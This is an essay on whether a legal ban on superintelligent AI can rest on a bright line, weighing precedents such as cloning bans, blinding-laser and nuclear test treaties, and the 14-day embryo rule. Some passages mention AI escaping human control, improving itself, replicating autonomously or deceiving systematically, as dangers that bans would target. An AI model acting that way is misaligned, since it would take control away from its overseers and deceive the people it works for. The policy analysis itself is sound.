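# Can a ban on AI have a bright line? The comparison with human cloning and blinding lasers

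## What a bright line is and why AI is compared with cloning and blinding lasers

Some writers on arms control and AI policy argue that a ban on a technology lasts when everyone can recognise what is forbidden, and that artificial intelligence (AI) offers nothing so recognisable to forbid. A cloned baby has either been born or not, and an army either equips its soldiers with lasers made to blind people or does not. AI, by contrast, comes in degrees and is part of thousands of ordinary products, and people disagree about what counts as AI.

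Most later discussion resembles the argument that Scharre and Lamberth made in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). They surveyed attempts to restrain weapons, from ancient prohibitions on poison to modern treaties, and concluded that agreements work better when they have a clear and simple focus, as the bans on poison gas and blinding lasers do. "No AI", they wrote, "lacks the clarity of 'no gas'". They were writing about military AI, and thought states might still agree to limit particular uses of it. People now make the same argument against proposals to ban the most powerful AI altogether.

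### Rules, standards and proxies

A bright line is a boundary clear enough that the parties bound by it and outside observers agree on which side a case falls. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a bright line, since the driver, the police officer and the judge can all read the same number. Lawyers call the speed limit a rule because it fixes in advance what is forbidden. "Drive with care" and a law against products that pose an "unreasonable risk" are standards, which leave somebody, usually a court, to judge each case.

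Rules forbid some harmless acts and permit some dangerous ones. A speed limit of 50 is over-inclusive when it forbids a harmless 60 on an empty road at dawn, and under-inclusive when it permits a 45 that could kill someone in thick fog. Both errors arise because speed is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the danger legislators care about. The minimum age for buying alcohol also relies on a proxy, since a shop assistant can check a date of birth but not maturity.

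A purpose test depends on what the maker designed a thing to do, so it requires no measurement. A law against carrying tools designed for picking locks covers a set of lock picks but not a hairpin, though a practised thief can open the same door with either. Scharre and Lamberth think that bans on weapons still in development work better when they are based on intent, because nobody can foresee the technical details. But an outsider has to infer the intent.

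### Schelling's focal points

To explain why parties settle on one line and not another, the debate borrows from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) asked how people coordinate when they cannot talk. His example is a man who loses his wife in a department store. Working out where she would like to go does not help him, because she is busy working out where he will go. They need a place where each expects the other to expect them to go. Such a place is a focal point, an option that parties settle on because each expects the others to settle on it too.

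Schelling tried puzzles of this kind on a small sample that he described as unscientific. When he told people to meet a stranger in New York without arranging a place or time, most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station and nearly all chose noon. People found each other more easily at a place that was the only one of its kind. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each went to a different one.

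Schelling applied the idea to bargaining and then to war. A negotiator who lowers a demand from 60 per cent to 50 can hold firm there, but one who drops to 49 looks ready to concede more. The main armies of the Second World War refrained from using gas on each other, largely by unspoken agreement, and Schelling thought the simplicity of "no gas" was an important reason. Allowing "some gas" would have raised the questions of how much, where and under what circumstances. He concluded that tacit agreements need terms that differ in kind from the alternatives and "cannot simply be a matter of degree".

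The argument that a ban on AI cannot hold relies on this conclusion, perhaps too heavily. Schelling drew it for adversaries who cannot or will not negotiate openly. He thought focal points still attract adversaries who can talk, but less strongly, and any treaty on AI would be negotiated at length. A focal point can also be a number. When Schelling asked 41 people to name a sum of money, with a prize if all named the same one, 12 wrote $1,000,000 and only three wrote anything other than a power of ten. A line can also be bright without being a focal point. For example, a speed limit of 53 would be as clear as a limit of 50, but nobody would arrive at it without being told.

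### How cloning and lasers came into the AI debate

In 1995, states adopted a protocol to the UN convention on conventional weapons that forbids laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so whether a laser is banned depends on the purpose it was designed for. According to Human Rights Watch, the weapon was still in development at the time. Scharre and Lamberth judged in 2022 that the ban had "worked remarkably well to date", and as of late 2026 there is no confirmed case of an army using such lasers in combat.

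Cloning bans forbid reproductive cloning, which is making a cloned embryo in order to bring a child to birth. Some of the countries with these bans allow research cloning, where the embryo is made for laboratory study or treatment. Most of the bans came after Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. No treaty against reproductive cloning binds every country. The company Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned baby in 2002 but never produced evidence, and as of late 2026 nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human.

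The comparisons with cloning and blinding lasers entered the debate about AI in different ways. The laser comparison came from weapons law. Twenty years after the protocol banning blinding lasers, Human Rights Watch cited it as a model for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without a human decision. The organization argued that critics of both weapons had raised the same concerns, including the risk of proliferation and the need to protect legitimate technology. *Challenges in Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons under International Law* (2020) also treats the laser ban as an important example of a successful early ban.

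People who want to restrict AI have cited human cloning to counter the view that a technology's development cannot be stopped. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy called for "relinquishment" of technologies that are too dangerous, including AI, but he drew on the history of nuclear and biological weapons, as Matthijs Maas recounts in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog. Human cloning appears as a precedent at least as early as December 2022, when Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, listed it with nuclear energy, geoengineering and other technologies that people had held back out of concern about safety or ethics, despite their probable economic value. Three months later, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's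 newest model, for at least six months. The letter said that society had "hit pause" on other technologies, and human cloning was the first example in its footnote. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, also put cloning first in a similar list in an essay that he posted in November 2023 and later revised as *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2024), where he argued for hard limits on the computation behind AI.

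All of these writers used cloning to show that people can decline a technology they could develop. That is a weaker claim than saying AI resembles cloning in the ways that made refusal possible. Maas, who was sympathetic to restraint, had already cautioned that AI lacks many of the features that contributed to earlier coordinated bans.

The question of definition became pressing on 22 October 2025, when Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus ..." and strong public support. Early signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon. By August 2026 the institute counted more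 than 134,000 signatures.

Critics asked what exactly the prohibition would cover. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, debated this with Max Tegmark, the institute's president, in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, which Shapira hosted. Ball called the idea of a ban, and of superintelligence itself, "quite nebulous". His objection was over-inclusion, as described above. He argued that a ban needs a statute with a definition, and that the definition would cover things people want. He asked the audience to imagine an AI that has largely solved mathematics, speeds up research in many sciences, including AI, and beats everyone at coding and legal reasoning. He expected such a system by about 2030 and thought it could exist without the dangers that Tegmark feared.

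Even the signatories read the statement differently. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, took it to rule out any action with a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence. That reading makes the statement a standard, since somebody would have to judge what chance is substantial.

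### What a ban on AI would have to define

Part of the trouble lies in how developers make these systems. They train a modern AI model rather than writing it line by line. They start with a neural network, a mathematical function with hundreds of billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program feeds the network text, has it predict the next word, compares the prediction with the actual next word, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Specialised chips repeat this an enormous number of times. Developers then usually train the model further on tasks where people or other programs can grade its answers. As the model learns to predict text, it also gains other skills, some of which, Aguirre notes, seem to have little to do with predicting words. More training has reliably made models better, but developers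 cannot tell in advance which new abilities will appear.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two numbers. Aguirre estimated that training GPT-4 and comparable models took about 10²⁵ FLOP, a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and that the largest training runs had grown a hundred-million-fold in ten years. Inference compute is the computation a finished model uses each time it works on a task, and it increases when the model reasons at length before answering.

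Abilities build up gradually in this process, with no step that corresponds to placing a cloned embryo in a womb, and Aguirre saw no particular reason to expect a sudden jump to something fundamentally different. A training run, however, is an event with a date, a place and a countable number of operations, which is why people who want a bright line for AI so often use training compute as the proxy.

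The terms for more capable AI are less settled. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people across most mental work, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. Both definitions are disputed, and supporters of a ban have not agreed on a wording. The note that introduces the statement describes AI that can outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", while Hardin's announcement uses "most cognitive tasks". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refers to AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". The differences matter for a case like Ball's. An AI that outdid everyone at mathematics, code and law but was poor at judging people might count as superintelligence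 under "most" but would not under "all".

Another way to mark forbidden AI is to draw red lines, which are named uses, capabilities or behaviours that are off limits under any circumstances. A capability is what a model can do when somebody asks or pushes it, and a behaviour is what it actually does. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a law paper on the legal status of AI, considers a ban on systems capable of unrestricted self-replication or of forming goals independently. It cites human cloning as proof that red lines can exist, but concedes that the law cannot easily define "likeness to a human mind" in computational terms.

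Ball's question has drawn three answers. Ball himself argues that AI has no natural edge, so any definition broad enough to stop the dangerous systems will also stop valuable ones. Scher and colleagues reply in effect that governments can set a line where no natural one exists, as they do in traffic law. Their draft agreement prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and lets the parties revise the number. Tegmark argues that the law can manage without defining superintelligence, and has pointed out that campaigners against child labour did not wait for a definition of "child" or "labour". Under his approach, a developer would have to satisfy independent experts that a system's harms are acceptably small, as a drug company does for a medicine.

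These answers rest on different beliefs about the precedents. Anyone who thinks a ban needs a discrete object assumes that the lines around blinding lasers and cloning are sharp, and that this sharpness made the bans hold. Scharre and Lamberth stress clarity, but they rank a weapon's military value as the largest influence on whether states want to restrain it. A line set by agreement needs a proxy that stays close to the danger as the technology changes, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms keep increasing the capability that a given amount of training compute can produce. Red lines around capabilities or behaviours depend on tests that can reliably detect them. Tegmark's scheme doesn't need a sharp boundary, but it does need a body whose case-by-case judgement companies, and eventually rival governments, will accept.

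## The view that AI gives a ban nothing discrete to forbid

No single writer sets out the whole of this argument, but several supply parts of it. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. Restraint needs a line that everyone can recognise. For arms control to succeed, Scharre and Lamberth write, lines "clearly delineating what is and is not permitted must exist".
2. AI is a general-purpose technology, in their words "akin to electricity or the internal combustion engine", and not a discrete weapon such as the submarine or the blinding laser.
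3. Its abilities grow by degrees. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, writing in their newsletter AI Snake Oil in May 2025, saw "no clear capability threshold that has particular significance".
4. Any cut-off is therefore one choice among many, and it will forbid useful systems or miss dangerous ones. Dean Ball told Max Tegmark, in the debate that Shapira hosted in November 2025, that a legal definition would end up "banning many things that we would want".
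5. Parties with different interests will therefore dispute where the line lies, and a line in constant dispute restrains nobody.

Of these writers, only Ball was arguing against a ban on superintelligence. Scharre and Lamberth were writing about armies, and Narayanan and Kapoor were asking whether a company's announcement of AGI should change anyone's plans. The fifth step draws most on Schelling.

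### A pledge of "no industrialization"

Scharre and Lamberth argue that "no AI" would be a poorer rule than "no gas" because people disagree about which software counts as AI, and because the field is so broad that pledging to keep it out of war would be like pledging "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. Such a pledge would have left it unclear whether a state could move its troops by civilian railway or make rifles in a factory. Much military AI will also do non-combat work, such as predicting when a vehicle needs repair or sorting images, and all of it makes an army somewhat more effective.

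Ball makes a similar argument about domestic law. He told Tegmark that American regulators inspect the restaurant that serves a ham sandwich, but not the computers that helped get the ham there. He thinks an AI model, like a computer, does too many things to be a good target for regulation. If the fear is that somebody will use AI to design a pathogen, he would rather control a physical step, by requiring DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders.

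The comparison with industrialization is weaker than it seems, because states banned some industrial products even though they could not have renounced industry itself. Their limits on submarines and aircraft failed, but Scharre and Lamberth note that unclear definitions were not the reason. Similarly, people who want to prohibit superintelligence propose to stop development of only the most capable AI systems, not to ban uses such as image sorting. The argument against them therefore depends on whether anything separates those systems from the rest.

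### Whether AI's abilities grow by degrees

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI is unlike the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a goal that nobody could mistake, since "an explosion epitomizes observability", and reaching it changed the world at once. They expect AGI to have neither an unmistakable milestone nor an immediate effect. They argue that its economic effects will take decades to spread, as those of electricity did, and that its dangers depend on both what a system can do and how much power people give it.

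They also think every way of defining AGI is flawed. OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", describes the state of the world rather than a property of the system. No laboratory can test for it, because whether an AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether anyone lets it experiment on patients. Other definitions require the system to have humanlike understanding, which is hard to observe. Most definitions rely on test scores, which developers can raise without making the system more useful.

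Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, explained in 2026 why AI systems meet some definitions of AGI but not others. Progress has been "jagged", with systems far better at some tasks than at others. If AI had progressed evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, a system would have met all the definitions at about the same time. Serious people announced that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away. Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" and places today's best systems inside it. A legislature that banned AGI in 2026 would first have had to debate whether it already existed.

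She still finds "superintelligence" useful as a term for a fuzzy cloud that remains some way off, but on her account the word stops helping when a system comes close to the line. That is a problem for a statute, because courts and inspectors need the word most in those close cases.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues including Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, is the most detailed attempt at a numerical definition. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use a theory that psychologists built from about a century of ability tests on people. They take ten broad abilities from the theory, weight them equally, and set tasks for the narrower skills within each. General knowledge, for instance, is divided into common sense, science, social science, history and culture, at two points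 each. A system that can do everything on the list scores 100%.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
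| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The only point on the scale that isn't arbitrary is 100%, where a system matches an educated adult on every measure. Below that, no clear line separates 57% from 58%, so a legislator who wanted to stop development short of AGI would have to pick an arbitrary number.

The total also depends on the weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions deserves to be called generally intelligent, however many points it scores elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weights could be reasonable and that the total could mislead, since a system with a form of "amnesia" could still reach 90%. If the law forbade systems above 80%, a system that cannot store memories but is perfect at everything else would be illegal under equal weights, with a score of 90%. If memory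 storage counted for 28 points and the other nine abilities for eight each, the same system would score 72% and be legal.

The score is weak evidence of gradual growth. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed results for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and two scores cannot show whether the path between them was smooth. The scale also has a ceiling. GPT-5 already has all ten points in mathematics, so a later model that proved a famous theorem would score no higher in that subject.

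Epoch AI, a research group, rates many more models on a common index of capability. It puts Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025, at about 144 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, at about 155. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.1 ranges from roughly 142 to 150, so a regulator who had set a limit at 145 could not have said with confidence whether the model exceeded it.

Some gains look much less gradual. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules the player must work out while playing. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted.

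Because scores rose so steeply, the exact cut-off matters less. If a law had forbidden models above a certain score on this test, moving the line from 20% to 60% would have changed when it first applied by eight months at most. Measurement is the harder problem, because within one month the same model scored well below 100% in one setup and 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Under a ban, its developer would have had good reason to prefer the lower score. A single score can also hide different weaknesses. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* compared the recorded reasoning of two models from spring 2026 with a written strategy for each game, and found that they shared some ways of failing but not others.

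### A system that has largely solved mathematics

Ball had run into the problem of definition in government, where he helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The plan uses neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence", partly, he said, because its many authors could not be sure they meant the same thing by those words. He feared that a ban would in practice single out a numbered product, with legislators allowing GPT-6 but forbidding GPT-7 because they found it too frightening. GPT-7 might be no more than the useful mathematician and lawyer of his example, yet he asked of such a system, "how is that not superintelligent?"

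Ball's example has become less hypothetical, because parts of the system he expected by about 2030 arrived in 2026. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard certain logic problems are to solve. Many other results relied on that assumption. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and the community behind Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, certified it the next day. *Quanta Magazine* reported in December that the problem of P versus NP was still open.

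Most of the definitions in use in 2025 would not have covered these models. The note to the Statement on Superintelligence and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues both require AI to outperform people at all, or essentially all, cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues, who define superintelligence separately from AGI, follow the philosopher Nick Bostrom in requiring AI to greatly exceed people in "virtually all domains of interest". The best public models of November 2026 still fell short of a full score on the standard version of a set of games that people can solve. If the models behind the theorems were similar, they met none of the three definitions. Only the looser wording in the Future of Life Institute's announcement, "most cognitive tasks", leaves room for doubt, because somebody would have to list the tasks and count them.

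So Ball's objection holds against a statute that lists particular feats, such as proving major open theorems, but not against the stricter wordings, which would have allowed his mathematician. However, the stricter wordings avoid over-inclusion only because they don't apply until AI beats people at nearly everything, and some dangers may arise sooner. Hendrycks and colleagues name several kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including one that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and one that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on power grids, neither of which has to be good at everything.

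The system in Ball's example also speeds up AI research, which many of his opponents consider the most dangerous ability of all. Tegmark fears a loop in which AI improves itself with no human involved. Ball replied that every general-purpose technology contributes to its own improvement, as when people use iron to make better iron, and that none has yet led to runaway improvement. He put the chance of AI taking over the world and killing large numbers of people at around 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if AI goes unregulated. Two people with such different estimates could agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about whether to forbid it, and no definition of superintelligence would resolve that disagreement.

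Ball's objection was partly about timing. He said people will need more specific terms as superintelligence comes closer, and he conceded that laws might eventually restrict what developers can build.

### The AGI clause in the Microsoft–OpenAI contract

Microsoft and OpenAI have already tried to attach legal consequences to the arrival of AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, it became the preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies". According to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology were to lapse if OpenAI achieved AGI.

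The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. That is almost word for word the definition that Narayanan and Kapoor say no laboratory can test. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's board was to decide whether AGI had arrived, so OpenAI would be judging a claim it stood to gain from.

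Under a later agreement, from 2023, OpenAI would reportedly have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems able to earn its early investors their maximum returns, about $100 billion, The Decoder wrote, citing the news site The Information. Profit is easy to measure but is a poor proxy for intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone can bring in billions without being intelligent. And because the reported wording concerned systems able to generate the profit, not profit already made, somebody would still have had to forecast what a system could earn.

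By 2025, Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they could soon declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark, according to a press report that OODA Loop summarised. The Decoder reported that Microsoft was meanwhile withholding approval of OpenAI's corporate restructuring to get the clause removed.

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI compromised. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Until the panel did so, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. But the new terms reduced how much depended on the panel. Microsoft's rights to models and products would now run to 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 if the panel had not verified AGI by then. If Microsoft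 used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI itself before any declaration, a limit on computing power would apply.

The arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026 the companies said the definition and the process were unchanged. On 27 April Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison and the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) both interpret the announcement to mean that the clause is no longer in force.

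This is good but not conclusive evidence for the fifth step of the argument. Only two parties were involved, they had a working relationship and a contract that courts could enforce, and they still preferred a fixed date to a definition of AGI. But with so much money at stake, each side had a reason to contest almost any definition, and there is no public record of the panel ever ruling on a case. The companies could also end a revenue share on a fixed date regardless of what AI could do by then. Legislators lack that option because a ban aimed at dangerous AI has to depend on what AI can do.

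### Useful cut-offs on a sliding scale

The best reply to this argument is that a gradual change can still have a useful cut-off. People mature gradually, but laws on voting and contracts use the eighteenth birthday. Tegmark made a similar point about laws against child pornography, where people agreed that some ban was necessary before experts settled whether "child" meant under 16 or under 18.

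Blood alcohol is an even closer parallel, because impairment increases with every drink. Most American states set the limit for drivers at 0.08%, and many European countries set it at 0.05%. Neither number corresponds to a threshold in the human body, and a driver at 0.079% is about as dangerous as one at 0.081%. Both limits still keep many drunk drivers off the road. A limit can work even if it is an arbitrary choice within a sensible range, so the fact that a line is one choice among many does not show that it cannot work.

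But these cut-offs have advantages that a limit on AI capability would lack. Anyone can work out the same age from a birth certificate, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended on the software around the model. Alcohol affects drivers much as it did fifty years ago, while tests of AI can go out of date within a year. Legislators can also lower an alcohol limit if accident figures show it was too high, but Tegmark wants a ban because he thinks the first serious mistake with superintelligence could be the last. The remaining objection is therefore more about measurement than gradual growth. A stable and widely accepted measure of dangerous ability would answer much of it, even if ability rose smoothly.

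A sharp break in AI progress would go further and refute the third step. It would have to be a difference in kind that outsiders could recognise and that coincided with the danger. A new ingredient might qualify, but a rapid rise in percentage scores would not. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories, and Narayanan and Kapoor described AI that learns on the fly as an open research problem. If such learning turned out to require a distinctive technique, and the serious dangers came only with that technique, a law could forbid it, much as cloning laws can forbid placing a cloned embryo in a womb. Nobody has shown that the dangers depend on any one technique.

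Narayanan and Kapoor themselves suggest one possible break, AI that improves itself without limit. They doubt that it will happen but concede that it could bring "some discontinuities in impact", and they want early warning systems for it. Toner suggests another, self-sufficient AI, which would no longer need people to supply it with energy or chips. Everyone would probably notice AI that ran its own power stations and chip factories, but a ban adopted then would come too late. A break would be useful to legislators only if it became visible while people could still stop developing AI.

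## The view that a line for AI can be set by agreement

On this view, negotiators and lawmakers can create a bright line for AI by picking a point, writing it down and attaching a penalty to crossing it, without waiting for a visible break in AI progress. Voting ages and drink-driving limits came about this way, so the lack of a natural dividing line in AI would make a ban harder to draft but not impossible.

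### Forbidding what comes before the harm

The lawyer Katalina Hernandez (2025), in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, argued for choosing a line because she thought many campaigners had not. They often described what they wanted to ban as any AI that could lead to human extinction. A law defined by that outcome would apply too late, she wrote, since "extinction leaves no survivors to enforce it". Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, has since made a similar call in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026). He wants Britain to prohibit AI "vastly more capable than humans across every domain" that could evade human control, but he offers no measurement that an inspector could use to decide which systems qualify.

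Hernandez would instead forbid precursors, the measurable conditions that come before a harm and make it possible. European regulators can already fine a company for poor data security before anyone steals the data, and an American exporter who ships restricted software without a licence commits an offence regardless of motive. For AI, she listed the abilities to replicate autonomously, acquire resources at scale and deceive systematically, but stressed that these were only illustrations.

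She wants precision because she has worked in corporate law and knows how companies' lawyers exploit vague rules. Multinationals arrange their taxes to stay just within the letter of the law, and by her rough guess they achieve about 80% of what legislators meant to prevent. She thinks society can survive this kind of avoidance in tax but not in AGI. She also fears that legislators would copy the EU's AI Act, which prohibits selling or using certain systems but not building them, and punishes violations mainly with fines.

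Hernandez's point about timing is too strong. A regulator could enforce a law against AI that *could* cause extinction by judging the risk beforehand, as with any standard. Companies would not know in advance how the regulator would judge, and her real worry is that they would exploit this uncertainty. One commenter, who had worked around Japan's tax authority, replied that its officials use ambiguous lines to catch companies that obey the text of the law but defeat its purpose. Another pointed out that many proposals for a ban already use limits on chips or training compute, and Hernandez conceded that her description of the proposals had probably been too broad.

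### What the nuclear numbers do

Her main precedent is nuclear treaties, which, she wrote, succeeded by banning concrete precursors. Her four examples are 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, "zero-yield" tests, and missiles that carry 500 kg over 300 km, but only the rule on tests is a prohibition.

The two weights are accounting quantities. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. To decide how often to send them, the agency sets a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that inspectors should visit often enough that a state could not divert that much between visits. The weights are not legal limits, since a country may lawfully hold tonnes of plutonium under inspection, and one that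 has renounced nuclear weapons may not make a bomb from even 4 kg. The IAEA's glossary of terms (2001) "has no legal status".

These weights are also conventions, and they are disputed. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. Critics quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* wanted both weights reduced about eightfold, to roughly 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of highly enriched uranium. The IAEA still uses the values in its first glossary, from 1980. Moore notes that halving the plutonium figure would require inspections about twice as often, and member states would have to pay for them.

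The missile figures come from the Missile Technology Control Regime, which the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) describes as an informal, voluntary arrangement among 35 countries. These countries agree on export guidelines and apply them through their own laws. A government should begin with "a strong presumption to deny" the sale of any missile or drone that can carry 500 kg for 300 km, but it may approve a sale on "rare occasions". The guidelines do not stop a country from building such missiles for itself.

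The figures of 500 kg and 300 km have stayed the same, but the United States has changed how it applies the guidelines to some drones. From 2017 it asked its partners to relax the guidelines for these drones. After more than two years without consensus, the White House announced in 2020 that it would use its "national discretion" to treat certain drones slower than 800 km an hour as part of a less restricted category. In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a Reuters report that this could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 large drones.

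The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Testing*, 2026). It is not in force, because 44 named states must ratify it first and several, including the United States and China, have not. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* (2025) argues that all 187 signatories are still bound to respect its purpose. Only North Korea has tested a nuclear weapon this century.

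The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) sets no numerical limit on explosive yield, and any such limit would have permitted tests below it. Dorsey (2010), in *The CTBT and Zero Yield*, a presentation from the Sandia weapons laboratory, notes that the words "zero", "yield" and "threshold" do not appear in the treaty. A yield of exactly zero is physically impossible, because 8 kg of plutonium releases more energy through five minutes of radioactive decay than a gram of TNT does by exploding. During the negotiations, the United States favoured a limit equivalent to a few pounds of explosive, France and Russia wanted a higher one, and China argued for several hundred tons.

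According to the Arms Control Association, the main negotiating states take the nuclear test ban to begin where a chain reaction sustains itself. This threshold is a difference in kind that physicists found in nature. States that could have chosen a numerical limit thus settled on a line closer to Schelling's "no gas". The line did not end all disputes. *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing* (Kimball, 2019) reports that the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said in 2019 that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard, and that Russia denied this.

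Hernandez's examples therefore do not show that states banned nuclear precursors by number. Dorsey mentions a better example for Hernandez's argument, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons. Hernandez's examples support a more modest arrangement, in which the prohibition is general and inspectors and export officials use numbers to decide when to look closely. An AI treaty could use numbers in the same way, to trigger an inspection of a project without declaring it illegal.

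Even for that purpose, the nuclear numbers have an advantage. Physicists can determine a critical mass, the amount of material that will sustain a chain reaction, but one commenter on Hernandez's essay observed that nobody knows the equivalent for AGI. Inspectors can also weigh plutonium, whereas they would have to design tests for an ability to deceive. Hernandez dismisses limits on training compute as a blunt proxy that companies would learn to get round, yet compute resembles her kilograms of nuclear material more closely than the abilities she prefers do.

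### The 14-day limit on human embryos

The 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory is a better precedent for a chosen line, because a committee picked the number and a parliament made it binding. An advisory board to the US government first proposed the limit in 1979. It never became American law, though scientists there still use it as a guide (Baker Institute, 2022). In Britain, where the limit did become law, a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended it in 1984.

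Its members had begun with the questions that seemed most natural, such as when life begins and whether an embryo is a person. Warnock (1985), in *Moral Thinking and Government Policy*, recalled that these were questions of value, though they looked like questions of fact. Criteria may distinguish a yellow wagtail from a grey one, she wrote, but no set of criteria settles who is a person. The committee instead asked how people ought to treat an embryo, so it could propose a limit without defining a person, much as Tegmark thinks legislators can act without defining superintelligence.

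The committee also declined to draw the line at the capacity for pain, because a scientist could then have kept embryos alive for weeks under anaesthetic. According to Franklin's *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (2019), the committee chose the primitive streak at a meeting on 9 November 1983. The streak is a structure that forms in the embryo at about two weeks. An embryo has no trace of a nervous system before the streak forms and can no longer split into twins afterwards.

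Warnock proposed stating the limit in days because a count is clearer than a stage of development and easier to monitor, as she explained in a talk summarised in Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14-day rule*. In *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, Cook quotes her as saying elsewhere, "Everyone can count up to 14." She admitted that the number could have been different, "though not very greatly different". The committee was therefore free to choose a number within a narrow range that biology suggested.

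Parliament enacted the limit in 1990. The law forbids keeping an embryo beyond 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first. Many other countries adopted the same limit or a similar one.

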